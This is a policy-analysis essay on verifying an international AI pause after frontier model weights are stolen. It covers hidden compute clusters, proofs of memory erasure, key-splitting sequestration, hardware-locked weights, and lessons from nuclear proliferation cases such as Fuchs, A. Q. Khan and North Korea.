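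The method works in practice at a smaller scale. The largest published run of this type, Covenant-72B, used $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to train a model with 72.7 billion weights. But Rahman fitted the main efficiency estimates to experiments on models with at most 16 billion weights and at most 16 copies training at once, so the costs of the larger runs are extrapolations.

MIRI changed its draft in response to Rahman's results before his paper came out. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that owners would now have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in sixteen H100s. The post says this change nearly doubles the cost of hidden training at the frontier, while Rahman's later paper puts the increase at about 50% for a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP. Both say it forces the violator to use five times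 as many sites.

The new rule also closes most of the gap left by high-memory chips like the H20, because a thief could keep only 13 H20s unregistered instead of 107. Those 13 chips have 1,248 gigabytes of memory in total, so a model the size of Mistral Large 4 still fits, but the remaining memory could run only about 19 agents instead of 922.

Post-training would be restricted more than inference, because training normally needs several times as much memory. Rahman estimates that the largest model a violator could train at a single unregistered site would shrink from 240 billion weights to about 91 billion, less than a tenth of Mistral Large 4. The thief could split the stolen model across sites, which slows training, or use methods that adjust only a small share of the weights. Rahman treats fine-tuning as easier to distribute than the pre-training he simulated, so his results don't show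 that post-training a large stolen model across sites would be impractical.

His ratings of countermeasures are judgments rather than measurements:

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low |
| Limit on unregistered memory | Medium | Medium |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium |
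| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low |

### How weak methods combine

Several unreliable methods can still be fairly effective together. Suppose a state has hidden 320 H100s, and each method has the following assumed chance of exposing them in any given year.

| Method | Chance per year |
|---|---|
| Satellite and thermal images | 2% |
| Power records | 3% |
| Supplier data | 10% |
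| Whistleblowers | 8% |
| Foreign intelligence | 15% |

If the methods are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (0.98 \times 0.97 \times 0.90 \times 0.92 \times 0.85) \approx 33\%$$

The chance of discovery rises to 87% in five years. That is encouraging for a long freeze, but a violator may need much less time. This cluster could add $10^{23}$ FLOP to a stolen model in about four days, and the chance of discovery in that time would be only 0.4%.

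The methods may also all fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the state has put the cluster in a closed military complex where none of them works, and that otherwise each method is twice as likely to succeed as in the table. Each method's average chance of success is then unchanged. The combined chance of detection in the first year falls only slightly, from 33% to 29%. But after five years it is 49% instead of 87%, and it can never exceed 50%, because repeating the searches doesn't help if the cluster is in such a complex.

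Sometimes the connection between methods helps. A whistleblower can tell analysts which building to photograph, and a suspicious invoice can justify an inspection.

Governments also have to decide how much evidence they need before they act. Suppose there are 10,000 innocent sites and each of the five methods wrongly flags 1% of them each year. If inspectors act on a single flag, they will investigate about 490 innocent sites a year. If they wait until two methods flag the same site, that number falls to about ten. But the chance of finding the hidden cluster in a year also falls, from 33% to less than 5%, assuming the methods are independent. Inspectors who want both few false alarms and a good chance of finding the cluster need better methods or more intrusive access.

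### Assurance and secrecy

Giving inspectors more access can reveal secrets unrelated to the agreement. The inspections discussed in the 1963 test-ban talks would have helped tell underground tests from earthquakes, but they would also have created opportunities to spy.

War on the Rocks argues that the data used to verify limits on AI can also expose a country's secrets, and that better technology can make this problem worse. To check whether a training run stayed below the limit, inspectors may ask about chip numbers, network connections and workloads. The answers could also reveal how quickly a country can bring computing power into use, which sites support its armed forces, and how its best laboratory organises its work. If governments restrict the data to protect these secrets, more doubt remains about compliance, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more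 access. As AI tools get better at spotting violations, they also get better at extracting secrets from the same data, including data that inspectors collected years earlier.

The commentary proposes designing monitoring so that inspectors learn only whether the inspected country is complying, and so that the country can check what they collected and kept. It concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a capable state. It also considers an agreement milder than most of the drafts, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs to avoid surprising each other but could continue them.

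Stolen models make the conflict between monitoring and secrecy harder to avoid. Satellite images reveal relatively little about a laboratory's work, but they cannot detect a cluster of a few hundred chips. The methods that can detect one require access to sales records, employees and buildings. To prove that a model is stolen, inspectors may need the weights themselves, which the victim most wants to keep secret.

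## Verifying that weights were deleted or locked away

A government that gives up a model, whether to meet a treaty deadline or because inspectors found its stolen copy, has to convince other governments that the model is gone. Inspectors can confirm that a particular computer no longer holds it, but they cannot check every drive in the country. The alternative to deletion is sequestration, which keeps the weights but prevents any single party from using them.

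### Proving that a device is empty

Inspectors can't rely on a computer's own report of what it stores, because the owner controls the software that produces the report. A proof of secure erasure avoids this problem by filling the memory with something else. In the simplest version, described in *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019), the inspector sends as much random data as the device can hold and expects to get it back. Random data cannot be compressed, so a device that returns all of it has no room for a model.

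Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, use spot checks instead:

1. The inspector establishes how much memory the device has, say 1,000 blocks of 32 bytes, and sends 1,000 blocks of random data.
2. The device writes them over everything it held before, apart from the small program that does the writing.
3. The inspector picks a block at random, and the device has to send it back within a short time limit.
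4. They repeat this, for instance 50 times. The device passes if every answer is correct and on time.

Suppose the owner wants to keep a file of 100 blocks. The device then has room for only 900 of the random blocks, so each request has a 10% chance of exposing the missing data. The chance of passing all 50 is

$$0.9^{50} \approx 0.5\%$$

A cleverer cheater could try to store some information about the missing blocks in the remaining space. Bursuc and colleagues prove a limit that accounts for this, and in the example that limit is 0.64%.

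Inspectors need to make more requests to check a larger computer, because a model fills a smaller share of its memory. A rack of AI servers can hold about 500 terabytes, according to *Memory Wipes*, samdorey's post about experiments at the engineering firm Amodo Design. The smallest version of Mistral Large 4, at 300 gigabytes, would fill 0.06% of that. Inspectors would need about 7,700 requests for a 99% chance of detecting it, which would take less than eight seconds at a millisecond each.

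The proof depends on knowing the true size of the memory. A server with an undeclared drive can pass every check and still hold the model. The proof also assumes that no other device can help the server. Bursuc and colleagues use the time limit to rule out distant helpers, whose replies would arrive too late, but the machines in a data centre are metres apart. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, estimates that a server takes 70 to 200 billionths of a second to read its own memory and one or two millionths to fetch data from another server. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a timing device on the network can tell the two apart. Inspectors would therefore have to disconnect the machines from each other or wipe them all at once. Network switches also have memory, and samdorey has yet to work out how to wipe it.

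### Tests on real hardware

Most tests have used tiny devices. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) compared seven protocols on three microcontrollers with 138 to 440 kilobytes of memory. The protocols worked, although they took several seconds on slow devices, and none was best in every setting.

Sending 500 terabytes of filling to AI hardware over a 400-gigabit link takes nearly three hours, which samdorey wanted to avoid. In another protocol by Bursuc and colleagues, the inspector sends only a short random seed, and the device computes the filling from it. A cheater could then discard some blocks and recompute them on request, so the protocol makes each block depend on a long chain of others. Recomputing a missing block would take at least 65,536 steps, and the server processor that samdorey tested could do only about 40,900 in a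 millisecond, so it would miss a one-millisecond deadline.

samdorey reports only one complete wipe, on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer. It overwrote more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of working memory and all of an attached drive. From speeds measured on an Nvidia H200 and a server processor, samdorey calculated that wiping the working memory of one GB200 tray, a server with newer Nvidia chips, would take 43 minutes. Drives are much slower to wipe. A one-terabyte test drive averaged about 160 megabytes per second, and at that rate wiping the larger system's 15 terabytes of storage would take more than a day.

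Drives matter most for deletion because they keep their contents for years without power, while working memory loses its contents soon after losing power. Drives also contain spare storage cells that the computer cannot normally reach. If these cells added 7% to 15 terabytes of storage, they could hold 1.05 terabytes, enough for all of Mistral Large 4 at 8 bits per weight. The owner would need to tamper with the drives' internal software to use them, and Cankaya lists this kind of leftover capacity as an open problem.

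Gil-Pons and colleagues also distinguish their protocols from permanent destruction, which must make data unrecoverable even by a forensic laboratory. Removing malware doesn't require this, but a government that keeps its wiped drives could try to recover the old data. Inspectors might do better to shred the drives, since they cost far less than AI chips.

### Copies that nobody declared

Suppose the other parties think there is a 30% chance that a government has a secret copy of a model. The government lets inspectors erase all 40 copies it has declared, and every device passes. A government with a secret copy would have done the same, so the other parties should still put the chance at 30%. Better erasure protocols can't change this, because they apply only to the devices the government presents to inspectors.

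The secret copy would also make the wipe easy to reverse. A fast modern drive reads at least 8.5 gigabytes per second, so once the inspectors left, the owner could reload a one-terabyte model in about two minutes. Chip inspectors and intelligence agencies would then have to find the cluster running the copy.

Deleting a model's weights prevents later thefts but cannot reverse an earlier one, and it may even make the stolen copy more valuable. If a thief copied the model before the agreement and the owner then honestly deleted the original, the thief would have the only copy. The owner could no longer use the model to look for weaknesses that a thief might exploit. Inspectors would also lose the original, which they need to recognise a modified copy because a fingerprint matches only exact copies.

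### Registers, logs and interviews

Records can make secret copies less likely, especially copies made after the agreement starts. A copy register would list each copy of a model, the device that holds it, who has access and when inspectors confirmed its deletion. Inspectors could then compare the register with the company's other records. If the company's backup system shows that it made 43 copies and the register lists 40, the company would have to explain the other three. But large companies lose track of files by accident, so a gap in the register would often be a mistake. An owner who plans to cheat could also make the extra copy on a system that keeps no records.

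Access logs show who opened or transferred a file, but the developer writes these logs and can change them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes to prevent this by putting devices on every cable in and out of a data centre to compute a fingerprint of all the data passing through. Inspectors receive only the fingerprints. They can later select some and demand that the operator send the corresponding data to a secure facility for checking. If the operator had altered the data, it would no longer match the fingerprint.

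These devices would make it hard to copy a model over a network unnoticed. The owner could still try to send it past them by radio or through tiny changes in power use. Cankaya thinks engineers could realistically keep such hidden channels below a few kilobits per second, but not eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, the 300-gigabyte version of Mistral Large 4 would take 76 years to send, so the owner would again have to carry the model out on a drive.

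These methods only cover copies made after the equipment is installed. For earlier copies, inspectors depend on whatever records the developer kept for its own purposes. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that data centres could routinely produce verifiable records before any formal agreement exists. These records would mainly help inspectors check claims about training and match published models to reported training runs. If they also covered outgoing data, inspectors could use them to reconstruct where a model had gone.

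Interviews with staff can fill some of the remaining gaps. An engineer may remember a backup at a contractor's site that is missing from the register, and will probably say so if the company is honest. Deliberately hidden copies are harder to find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective, but Baker and colleagues consider it unclear how effective interviews would be, because that depends on how well accomplices can lie. A single administrator could also copy a model onto a drive without help, and interviewers might never think to question that person.

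### Splitting the key

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key can read it. Two rivals can use it to lock a model so that neither can open it alone. Suppose an American company encrypts its weights with its key, and Chinese officials then encrypt the result with theirs. To reopen the model, the officials would remove the outer layer, and the company would then remove the inner one. The officials would never see readable weights.

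China would still have to trust that the company had not kept a copy that was unencrypted or encrypted only by the company itself. The company would therefore have to wipe its other devices, and even that would not rule out undeclared copies. The company could also have locked away a terabyte of random data while keeping the real model elsewhere.

Before the Chinese officials add their layer, inspectors could test the file by rerunning some of the company's recorded work, as they would in a declared data centre. This normally requires a computer that both sides trust, but Cankaya's design uses at least three isolated computers inside the owner's facility. Each side trusts a different one, and a third party trusts another. All the computers do the same work, and a result leaves the room only if their outputs match.

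The United States would have to rely on China to keep the outer key safe and to use it when asked. This is a serious weakness, because the United States would most want its model back if it discovered that China had secretly kept a model, and China would then have strong reason to refuse.

The parties could reduce this risk by dividing the outer key among three other states so that any two of them can reconstruct it. Adi Shamir published a method for this in 1979. The American company would then need two of the three states to cooperate before it could unlock the weights. The three states could not read the weights even if they worked together, because they would lack the company's own key. But the company would have to persuade only the two most lenient states. If two of the three were close American allies, China might not consider the model locked.

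The cryptography is mature, and banks and software companies routinely use keys that several people must unlock together. But rival governments do not appear to have used such keys to lock up a frontier model.

### Guarding the drives together

The parties could also keep the drives in a vault that both guard. Unpowered drives are much simpler to monitor than a working data centre, since nobody has to check what any chip is doing. Guards from both sides would watch the door, the walls and each other, and could compare the drives' serial numbers with the register.

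It helps that the vault needs few electronics. Cankaya argues that two rival states cannot build a complex chip that both would trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by slightly altering the chemistry of its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya therefore relies on guards, cameras and parts that either side can examine, such as optical fibres that split a signal in two.

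*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes access controls that third parties could verify and tamper-evident cameras that they could access. The technologies for such a data centre exist piecemeal, but nobody has yet extended them to a whole site.

A jointly guarded vault is better at revealing a seizure than preventing one. The host state's soldiers can overpower a few foreign guards and take the drives within an hour. The other parties would know at once, but if the weights were not encrypted, the host could start using them the same day. A vault in a neutral country would require both rivals to trust that country, and the neutral country's government or foreign commandos could still take the drives. The arrangement is much stronger if reading the drives also requires a key held by another country. The host could then seize only unreadable data, and the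 foreign guards could make sure that nobody destroyed the owner's property while it was in storage.

### Weights that load only on approved chips

Locking weights to particular chips would allow people to keep using a model while making stolen copies of the file useless. The most developed version is the Weight Custody Manifest, a standard that the company OPAQUE released in September 2026. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how it works. The file stays encrypted until a computer requests the key from a server called a key broker. The computer's processors send signed evidence identifying themselves and the program they are running. If this evidence meets the model developer's conditions, the broker sends the key in a form that only that program can open. The developer can withdraw access later.

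OPAQUE says it has run this exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on servers with AMD and Intel processors. Outsiders can't confirm that with the public demonstration, which uses synthetic evidence and a placeholder key in an ordinary program. The 91 public tests check the logic of the procedure but skip the cryptographic check of the AI chip. The standard is still a developer preview.

It was also designed to control what happens to a model after the developer hands over a copy. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique said it "protects the model from the customer". The developer keeps the original and can run it anywhere. For a treaty, each developer would have to encrypt or erase that original as well, and the parties would have to run the key broker jointly, so that no government could approve its own secret data centre.

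All parties would also have to trust the companies that make the chips, which would be hard for China because those companies are American. A government that holds an approved chip can take it apart in a laboratory. Pogorelec notes that a valid signature does not show whether an attacker has extracted the signing key from the hardware, and that physical attacks on such chips are well documented. After one successful attack, the government could impersonate an approved computer, get the decryption key and copy the weights, and withdrawing its access would no longer help.

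A stronger version would build the rule into the chips that trained the model. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes hardware that could require any weights leaving it to be encrypted, so an unencrypted copy might never exist outside the chips. The report says several technical problems remain unsolved, and the rule would not cover models trained on older hardware.

### Which arrangement tempts a party to keep a copy

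A government might keep a secret copy to gain an advantage or as insurance, in case another government did the same. Insurance can tempt even a government that would prefer everyone to comply. Cankaya uses a standard condition from research on hidden cheating, which is that a party is deterred if the chance of being caught times the cost of being caught exceeds the expected gain. For an insurance copy, a government is tempted if

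$$q \times L > d \times P$$

Here $q$ is the chance that a rival has kept a copy, $L$ is the loss the government would avoid by having one too, $d$ is the chance that someone discovers the government's copy, and $P$ is the penalty if they do. The table assumes that $q$ is 20%, $d$ is 10%, and $P$ is 100 on an arbitrary scale.

| Arrangement | Loss avoided ($L$) | Value of a secret copy | Expected penalty | Tempted? |
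|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 100 | 20 | 10 | yes |
| Sequestration, and the owner can reopen the model quickly | 20 | 4 | 10 | no |
| Sequestration, and the rival can refuse to reopen it | 100 | 20 | 10 | yes |

Sequestration reduces the temptation only if a government that catches its rival cheating can get its own model back. The prospect of that recovery also makes cheating for advantage less attractive, because the other side would soon have the same model. But the result depends heavily on $d$. A drive in a safe gives inspectors very little to find, and if the chance of discovery is 2% instead of 10%, the expected penalty falls to 2 and a secret copy is worth the risk in every row. Cankaya argues that a cheater who fails to stay hidden even once is caught, but this applies better to someone who runs forbidden workloads every day than to someone who hides a drive once.

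The loss from deletion also depends on how quickly a government could train the model again. The training run that would take 10,000 hidden H100s 585 days would in theory take a million H100s about six days. A country with that many chips would lose fairly little by deleting its models, provided it kept the data and the training code. A country with few chips could not soon replace a deleted model, so it has a stronger reason to keep a copy. If China expects to remain short of chips, it should find sequestration easier to accept than deletion.

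If an honest party can reopen a sequestered model within days, so can a party that decides to leave the agreement. The parties could require the key holders to wait, say, 30 days after a request before unlocking a model. This would give the others a month's warning of an open breakout, but would also leave an honest government without its model for a month after it discovered that a rival had cheated.

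## States outside the agreement, and what nuclear history shows

A state outside the agreement does not violate it by stealing a leading model, and is not subject to its inspections. It can therefore do openly what a member state would have to hide, such as building a data centre and post-training the stolen model there.

A state outside the agreement gains most from stealing a model when the parties have stopped advancing their own. Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would catch up within a couple of years. Theft would shorten this to the time it takes to copy a file. The thief could then keep improving the model while the freeze prevented its original owner from doing so. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), also from MIRI, predicts that stolen weights would complicate global coordination for similar reasons.

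The parties could respond by leaving the agreement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines an agreement between the NATO states and China. Finke plans for an emergency in which an outsider that was far behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, which would give the remaining states time to stay ahead.

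But someone with stolen weights doesn't need a new frontier data centre. 1,000 H100s can add $10^{25}$ FLOP to a model in 117 days, by the breakout formula. The MIRI draft requires a year's notice to withdraw, so a party that gave notice on the day of the theft would still be bound when the thief's training run ended. It would also lose its large chip clusters on leaving. The parties would do better to stay and raise the training limits together. In an emergency, the head of the Technical Body can change the limits immediately for 30 days, unless the United States or China objects.

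Finke also mentions Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets a state leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks the emergence of an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the parties might qualify. However, the article covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and parties to a treaty with whole articles on non-parties would struggle to argue that they did not foresee one.

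### Remedies against a non-party

Most of the remedies in the MIRI draft work by withholding hardware. Article VI sets a presumption against selling AI chips or chip-making equipment to non-parties, and even ordinary advanced chips need authorisation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). It would build on American export controls, which already depend on Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea.

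Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but probably could not join the agreement as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it lets the IAEA inspect its facilities under an agreement that includes the United States.

| Remedy | Does it depend on scarce chips? | Effect after a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sell chips and equipment | yes | Limits growth, but leaves the thief its existing chips |
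| Refusing to rent out chips | yes | Still hurts a thief that has few chips of its own |
| Cutting off access to the parties' models | no | None for the stolen model |
| Offering chips to states that join | yes | Still attractive, since the stolen model needs chips |
| Sanctions | no | Can punish the thief, but cannot recover the copy |
| Sabotage and military strikes | yes, or the thief could simply replace its losses | Can destroy chips, but not every copy |

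The draft lets non-parties rent chips in member states because inspectors would monitor those chips for prohibited training. This monitoring would not stop a thief who only wants to run a model. Scher and colleagues say the parties could also ban chip rental and access to models over the internet, but the thief could still rent from another non-party. War on the Rocks similarly argues that even an agreement between Washington and Beijing would need help from other states that host chips and cloud services.

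Governments can cut off access to a model quickly, as the United States did with Fable and Mythos in June 2026. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) points out that the order also affected foreign nationals working legally in the country. A treaty could target non-parties more precisely, but a state with its own copy of the model would still have access.

Theft does less to weaken the rewards for joining. Under the MIRI draft, parties can own and make AI chips, subject to monitoring, without other members treating this as a threat. This offer is more valuable to a state that has stolen a model, because it now has something worth running on those chips. It could join and run the stolen model in a registered data centre. The other parties would be rewarding a theft, but they would gain the right to inspect the thief's chips.

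Sanctions do not depend on chips. The MIRI draft lists trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Miotti's treaty would have parties report to the Security Council people suspected of developing highly dangerous systems, but its main articles contain no chip embargo or sanctions against outsiders. The Council can impose duties on states that never signed a treaty, but any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution, so Council action would not work against Russia, for example, if it stayed out.

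The MIRI draft allows force as a last resort. Article II presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. This presumption covers a non-party that post-trains a stolen model with more than $10^{23}$ FLOP, but not one that only runs the model. The parties promise each other not to treat a justified strike as aggression, but the state under attack has made no such promise and may retaliate.

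Past attacks on nuclear programmes mostly destroyed equipment. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. Stuxnet, malicious software reportedly built by the United States and Israel, wrecked many Iranian centrifuges in 2010. For months after the air strikes, inspectors could not establish where Iran's several hundred kilograms of highly enriched uranium were. A model on a drive would be much easier to move before an attack.

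### Thousands of chips or a few dozen

By published counts, between 10% and 18% of the world's AI computing power is outside both the United States and China, so some non-parties could have thousands of chips from the start. Suppose one of them starts with the 10,000 H100s of the earlier example, which need 585 days to train a leading model but only 12 to add $10^{25}$ FLOP to a stolen one. The embargo would stop it from buying more chips and would then have to wait for the existing ones to break. If a share $a$ of them fails each year, the time for the stock to fall from $N_0$ to $N_1$ is

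$$t = \frac{\ln(N_0/N_1)}{-\ln(1-a)}$$

After a theft, the stock of chips would have to fall below about 320 H100s to keep that $10^{25}$ FLOP run from finishing within a year. This would take 33 years if 10% of the chips failed each year, and 12 years if 25% did. An embargo that is strong enough without a theft would therefore work far too slowly after one. Other countries can probably find a site that large, though, so their problem is deciding what to do about it.

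A state with only 32 H100s would need ten years to do the same post-training. It could run about 150 agents on a model of Mistral Large 4's size, which is enough to attack computer networks but not to automate an economy. An embargo would hardly affect it, since 32 smuggled H100s would cost about $1.6 million. A strike would require other countries to find a few servers in an ordinary room. The parties would therefore have to rely on better network defences and on threats to punish particular attacks.

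*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says that under most plausible agreements, anyone who wanted to automate forbidden research would need both unmonitored chips and a sufficiently capable model. It treats keeping such models from spreading as a second line of defence. The theft gives the state with 10,000 chips the model it lacked, but the state with 32 chips still lacks most of the hardware.

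It also matters whether the thief publishes the model. If it keeps the model secret, the parties have one government to bargain with, threaten or watch. If it publishes, anyone with a computer that has enough memory can run the model, including people in the parties' own countries, and an embargo on the thief would do little. The parties could then only try to prevent large modifications, as with any other published model.

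A state with few chips gives up less by publishing a stolen model, because it cannot make much use of an exclusive copy. It might publish to erase a rival's lead. It could also threaten to publish if anyone bombed its data centre, and the threat would be credible because a copy kept abroad would survive the attack. Nuclear-armed states have no real equivalent, because they can't instantly give every other country a bomb.

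### Soviet spies at Los Alamos

The best-known theft of nuclear secrets took place at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team there, gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, weeks before the first test. Theodore Hall, an American physicist, had also passed on information about it. The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the bomb on 29 August 1949.

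Soviet scientists had the essentials of a working design for about four years before they exploded a bomb. They spent much of that time finding uranium, building a reactor and extracting plutonium. Their first production reactor started only in June 1948. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb*, estimates that espionage saved one or two years. Soviet engineers tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own design in 1951, which fits that estimate.

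The Soviet Union also seized more than 100 tonnes of uranium compounds in Germany in 1945. Yulii Khariton, its chief bomb designer, later recalled an estimate that this uranium had saved about a year. If these estimates are right, the captured uranium helped the Soviet program nearly as much as the secrets stolen from Los Alamos.

### The A. Q. Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands from 1972 to 1975 for a subcontractor of the enrichment company Urenco. He returned to Pakistan with centrifuge designs and a list of suppliers. Pakistan still had to buy special steel and precision parts abroad, build thousands of machines and learn to run them. It produced weapons-grade uranium in the first half of the 1980s and tested nuclear weapons in May 1998.

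This theft was more useful than a stolen bomb design because it concerned the slow step. The AI equivalent would be stealing methods for making advanced chips, or for training models with far fewer of them.

Khan later sold the technology. From the late 1980s, his network supplied centrifuge designs or parts to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya also received plans for a nuclear weapon in about 2001 and ordered parts for 10,000 centrifuges. In October 2003 Western governments diverted a ship carrying some of these parts, and in December Libya gave up the programme. It had held the plans for about two years but had not produced any weapons-grade uranium.

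Libya is the strongest case for controlling materials when designs have already leaked. A state with a stolen AI model and no chips would be in much the same position, but it could start using the model with only a few servers.

The network's files were harder to contain than its centrifuges. Swiss investigators found weapon designs on computers belonging to the Tinners, a family of engineers who had worked with Khan. The Swiss government announced in 2008 that it had destroyed the files, but nobody could establish how many other copies existed.

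The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004 in response to the network. It requires all states, whether or not they have joined a treaty, to stop private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution could require every state to act against criminals who hold stolen models. It would be much less useful against a government that had itself ordered the theft.

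### States that stayed out of the NPT or left it

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, which entered into force in 1970, and all three acquired nuclear weapons. Israel, which neither confirms nor denies having them, built its reactor at Dimona with French help before the treaty existed. India exploded its first nuclear device on 18 May 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

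India's test led the main exporting countries to form what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts sales of nuclear technology. In 2008 the group exempted India from its main restriction, although India had kept its weapons and still refused to join the NPT. The suppliers had wanted to put countries outside the treaty at a disadvantage, but India, a large market and a useful strategic partner, eventually got much of the trade anyway. An embargo on AI chips could weaken in the same way if the country outside the agreement were an important customer.

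North Korea joined the treaty in 1985. In 1992, IAEA inspectors found that it had probably separated more plutonium than it had declared. It gave notice of withdrawal in 1993 but suspended the notice one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003, it announced that the withdrawal would take effect the next day. It tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006. Finke writes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. The Security Council imposed sanctions, but North Korea kept its weapons.

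When North Korea left the NPT, the treaty gave other states no right to collect its plutonium. The MIRI draft is meant to avoid this problem by requiring a departing state to surrender its chips, which Scher and colleagues say goes beyond what they found in earlier treaties. But a government willing to ignore a notice period might also refuse to surrender its chips, and the parties would again have to choose between sanctions and force.

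Four nuclear-armed outsiders in more than half a century is a fairly good record, considering how many countries had the industry and scientists to build a bomb. But it would be a failure by the standard of Scher and colleagues, who write that nobody can be allowed to break out and build superintelligence even once.

### South Africa's declaration

South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret and dismantled them before joining the NPT in July 1991. It then had to declare its nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors had to judge whether the declaration was complete. President F. W. de Klerk did not reveal the weapons programme until March 1993, after the government had destroyed many of the weapons documents.

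The inspectors estimated how much highly enriched uranium the country could have made by comparing years of operating records from the enrichment plant with the uranium that remained, including the waste. The first comparison showed an apparent discrepancy, partly because it was hard to determine how much uranium-235 the waste contained. They eventually concluded that the plant's possible output was consistent with the declaration.

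South Africa opened its sites to inspectors and had little reason to keep a secret bomb, but the inspectors could still judge its declaration only within the limits of their measurements. A non-party that later joined an AI agreement would be harder to check, because past AI workloads leave no waste for inspectors to measure. Old invoices and electricity bills might show how many chips it had used, but not whether it had copied a model.

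### Chips and fissile material

In the Soviet and Libyan cases, the design was available well before the material for a bomb. Pakistan's theft helped it get the material, but the work still took years. These few cases suggest that withholding the scarce physical ingredient delays a thief even after secrets have leaked. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, also likens controls on AI chips to export controls on fissile material. It treats protecting model weights as a separate task.

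The comparison is weakest for a thief who only wants to run the model. The plants that made uranium and plutonium took more than 80% of the Manhattan Project's budget, while Los Alamos took about 4%, so Fuchs stole the results of the cheaper part. In AI, the expensive part is training, and its results are in the weights, so a thief who steals them has a working product. For this thief, chips are more like the aircraft that carry bombs than the uranium inside them, because they determine how much the thief can do with a weapon he already has.

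A state can also share a model and still have it. A state that gives away 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium has that much less, which is some reason to be careful. Just as Khan could sell the same centrifuge drawings to several customers, a government with a stolen model could supply it to any number of allies. Each ally would need its own chips to run it but would not have to repeat the training.

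The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of contained uranium-235 as enough to make a bomb possible. That is about one part in 50,000 of the world's roughly 1,250 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, a share similar to 320 H100s in a stock of 20 million. But nuclear-armed states hold nearly all of the uranium, mostly under military guard. AI chips are ordinary commercial goods spread among companies, universities and cloud providers, and a buyer has many innocent reasons to want 320 H100s.

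An embargo by the parties would slowly reduce how much a state with a stolen model could run, because chips break and need spare parts. But a similar embargo on North Korea leaves its existing fissile material intact. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so a hidden stock remains usable indefinitely.

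## Chip caps, training caps and combined designs after a leak

The proposed designs are easiest to compare if they all face the same theft. Suppose two rival states have joined an agreement, and on its first day one of them copies the other's best model. As in the earlier breakout example, the model took $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP to train. It is about the size of Mistral Large 4. The thief also has a hidden cluster of one of these sizes:

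- 16 H100s can run about 23 agents at once. They would need 20 years to add $10^{25}$ FLOP of post-training.
- 1,000 H100s can run about 1,400 agents and would need 117 days.
- 10,000 H100s can run about 14,000 agents and would need 12 days.

These agent numbers assume that each group of 16 chips holds its own copy of the model. Larger groups would use less memory on duplicate weights, so the same chips could run more agents. Even with groups of 16, the thief with 10,000 chips would have nearly half as many agents as Anthropic's main internal platform had in August 2026.

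The physicist Aguirre (2025) proposes in *Keep the Future Human* to limit the total computing behind any AI output to $10^{27}$ FLOP and the speed of any AI system to $10^{20}$ FLOP per second. The combined design in the last row of the table includes a chip register, limits on training and post-training, and a cap on yearly chip production. MIRI's draft comes close to this combined design.

The second column lists what the thief may do without breaking the agreement any further. A thief willing to cheat can do whatever the chips allow until somebody finds them.

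| Design | What the thief may still do | What others would notice | What the honest parties lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on new training runs only | Run the model and post-train it without limit | Nothing, since none of this is a violation | New models above $10^{24}$ FLOP |
| The same cap, with post-training counted | Run the model, and post-train it with up to $10^{23}$ FLOP | Perhaps a large cluster, but not what it has been doing | Also major improvements to existing models |
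| Register of chips with monitored use | Run the model on 16 chips | 10,000 chips probably, 1,000 perhaps, 16 almost never | Also some secrecy about their data centres |
| Cap on chip stocks | Run and post-train the model on any chips within its quota | Chips above the quota, if someone finds them | Computing for companies, science and public services |
| Cap on yearly chip production | Run and post-train the model on chips it already has | New chips that go missing | Growth in computing |
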